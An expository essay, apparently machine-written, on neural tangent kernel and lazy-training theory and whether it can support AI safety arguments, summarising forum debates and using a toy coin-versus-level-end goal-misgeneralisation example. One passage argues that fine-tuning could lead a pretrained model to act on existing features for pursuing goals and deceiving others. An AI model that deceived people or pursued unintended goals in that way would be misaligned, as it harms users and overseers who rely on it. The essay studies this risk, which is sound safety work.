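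The experiment's definition of a function is also very coarse for safety purposes. A network with a backdoor and one without can give the same outputs on 100 ordinary images, and the experiment would then count them as the same function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies a smaller problem in which the inputs are strings of n bits. With 7 bits there are only 128 inputs, so researchers can determine a network's function completely by testing it on every input outside the training set, but a chatbot has far too many possible inputs for this.

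Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior strongly favours simple functions, which would explain why networks generalise well. In the discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 forum post, its author separates two claims. Mathematical results support the claim that functions with a high prior probability are simple, but not the converse, that every simple function has a high prior probability. A developer who wants a network to learn a simple rule would need the converse. For example, copying a binary number is a very simple rule, but a plain network trained only on odd numbers, which all end in 1, may also end its copies of even numbers in 1.

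### The dispute over features

The 2021 post argues that kernel and Gaussian process models can't fully explain real networks, because hidden neurons in real networks come to represent useful things such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. A kernel model could have a car detector only if it was there from the start, which the author considers extremely unlikely. Sampling very wide random networks is equivalent to using a Gaussian process, so the author doubts that Mingard and colleagues' result extends to complex tasks.

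One critic accepted the theorem but disputed this interpretation, because researchers who study the inside of networks often look at combinations of neurons, and some combinations change noticeably in the kernel limit. The author agreed that this happens to the combination that determines the output, but argued that almost all other combinations don't change.

The author also softened a claim about transfer learning, in which a network uses what it learned on one task for another. Training a kernel model on one task changes its starting point for the next, but this helps only if the features relate to the output in the same way in both tasks. If eyes count towards a positive answer in the first task and a negative answer in the second, the earlier training makes the second task harder to learn.

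Another commenter suggested that a large random network might already contain car detectors. Researchers have found that deleting the right connections from an untrained network can leave a subnetwork that performs about as well as a trained one. The author replied that there are exponentially many ways to delete connections, whereas a kernel has to use neurons in the proportions in which they occur. If only one neuron in 2⁵⁰ detects cars (a figure the author made up for illustration), car detectors have almost no influence on the kernel.

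The discussion resumed under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* in 2022. One participant argued that a theory of generalisation doesn't need to describe feature learning, because an ideal Bayesian learner can learn a great deal just by changing the probabilities of hypotheses it had from the start. A prior that gave the same predictions as a trained network would be useful even if it didn't describe the neurons. The 2021 post's author replied that such a prior would probably have to account for feature learning in some way, because feature learning is part of what makes networks work. This reply is a good reason to doubt that the NTK supplies such a prior, though it doesn't rule out that one exists.

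### An infinitely wide network as an ensemble

An infinitely wide network can approximate any function given enough data, but it may need an unrealistic amount. A toy model from the forum discussions illustrates this. In the model, a share p of the neurons in the last hidden layer already compute the right answer, +1 or −1, and the others output +1 or −1 at random. Training adjusts only the weight given to each neuron's output.

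Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each neuron a weight proportional to its overlap with the training labels. With d training examples, the overlap is d for a perfect neuron and typically √d for a random one. A neuron's contribution to fitting the labels is its weight times its overlap, so it is proportional to d² for a perfect neuron and to d for a random one. In total,

contribution of perfect neurons / contribution of random neurons = pd / (1 − p)

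If one neuron in a million computes the target rule perfectly, the network needs about a million examples before those neurons contribute half of its output. If the share of neurons computing a rule that takes C bits to describe is 1/2^C, a 40-bit rule needs about a trillion examples. A learner that could search through all 40-bit rules would need only about 40 examples, because each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules.

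The model exaggerates the problem for a classifier. On new inputs the random neurons cancel out, so the classifier's score is small but has the right sign, even if the perfect neurons contribute only 1 per cent. The main danger is a competing rule that also fits the training data. If the wrong rule is 10 bits shorter, about 1,000 times as many neurons compute it, so it gets about 1,000 times the weight. As in the coin example, more data on which the two rules agree doesn't help.

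The model also assumes that each neuron is either perfect or random, but many real features are partly useful. The calculation doesn't apply to the feature-learning limits, where training can turn useless neurons into useful ones.

### No new representations, no new goals?

The lack of feature learning seems to support the safety argument that lazy training can't give a network a new goal. The argument is that a lazy network forms no new internal representations, and an internal goal is a kind of representation.

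The conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can acquire a goal by using existing representations in a new way. In the coin example, both features existed before training and never changed. Training set only their coefficients, which determined whether the agent would pursue the coin or the end of the level. If a goal is a consistent tendency to bring about some outcome, the lazy agent acquired one. Since infinitely wide networks can approximate any function, theory doesn't rule out any particular pattern of behaviour either.

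The argument works better for a narrower kind of goal, an objective that the network stores and uses to search through possible actions. Lazy training can't build such a search mechanism neuron by neuron, and a random network is unlikely to contain much of one. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* expresses hope for a proof that a network is very unlikely to learn a certain kind of search algorithm. But a lazy network could still imitate the results of a search, which could be just as harmful.

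A pretrained model probably already has features that represent pursuing goals and deceiving others, because its training data contains many descriptions of people doing both. Fine-tuning could make the model act on those features without creating new ones. The argument therefore fails for fine-tuning, where training is most likely to be nearly linear.

A theory that assumes lazy training doesn't apply to pretraining if the model's abilities depend on feature learning, because training was not lazy while the model acquired them. A developer could make training lazy by multiplying the network's output by a large factor, but this made Chizat and colleagues' image classifiers far less accurate. Any gain in safety might come mainly from the model being less capable.

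### Predictions for networks that learn features

A small change to the coin example shows how far the kernel's prediction can be from the truth when the kernel changes during training. Let the score be

3u₁² × coin + u₂² × end

where training adjusts u₁ and u₂. If both squares start at 0.0001, the initial kernel again gives the coin feature nine times the weight of the end feature, so it predicts final coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. But each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, so the faster one pulls further and further ahead. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at about 0.9985 and 0.0015. If u₂² starts at 0.1 instead, the end feature finishes with a coefficient of 0.83, and the agent runs to the end of the level. The outcome depends on the initial weights as well as the features.

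Simon and colleagues describe a similar tendency in networks that start with small weights, which often learn some components of a task before others. Theorists can also explain why networks that learn features need less data. Suppose the label is a cubic function of a single direction in an input with 1,000 coordinates. A general cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients, but specifying the direction and a cubic in one variable takes only about 1,000 numbers. Unlike a kernel that treats all directions alike, a network that learns features can take advantage of this by turning its first-layer weights towards the relevant direction. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernels on tasks of this type.

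More recent work covers a few other cases. According to Simon and colleagues, several papers from 2025 give exact calculations, in a limit, of how two-layer networks with a quadratic nonlinearity behave. Also in 2025, Kunin and colleagues analysed how networks learn modular arithmetic, and Bordelon and colleagues studied how feature learning speeds up the fall in loss as models grow. Simon and colleagues also cite progress by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) towards predicting the rate of this fall from properties of the data. But each result depends on a particular kind of data or network, and no general framework connects them.

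These results also received a mixed response from alignment researchers. *Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, objects that their kind of theory isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, and so can't serve as a rigorous auditing tool. A more optimistic post by the same author followed within days. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits mean-field theory and the work that led to μP with predictions that held up in practice, but still considers it far from established which features a network will learn. The author adds in the comments that μP by itself has little relevance to safety.

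Some theorists hope to describe realistic networks by adding corrections to the kernel limit. A commenter on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, another 2026 post, argues that this keeps most of the kernel's poor generalisation, and that mean-field theories behave better. The modified coin example shows that the corrections can be large. If u₁² starts at 0.0001 and u₂² at 0.002, the initial kernel predicts coefficients of about 0.31 for the coin and 0.69 for the end, which would send the agent to the end of the level. After training, the coefficients are about 0.97 and 0.03, and the agent goes to the coin.

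Another disagreement is about whether to study the data or the learner. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* takes the limited success of learning theory with large language models as a sign that the explanation for generalisation lies mostly in the data. The post's author replies that the learner must matter too, because a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. Both matter in the coin example, where the data were consistent with two rules and the kernel weights or initial weights determined which one was learned.

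The data is usually easier for a developer to change. Suppose the training set also includes levels with the coin on the right and the end on the left. The coefficients must then satisfy c₁ − c₂ = 1 as well as c₁ + c₂ = 1, so c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, whatever the kernel weights are. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the relation between structure in the data and structure in trained models is central to alignment. But to add the right examples, a developer has to know, or guess, which wrong rule the network might learn.
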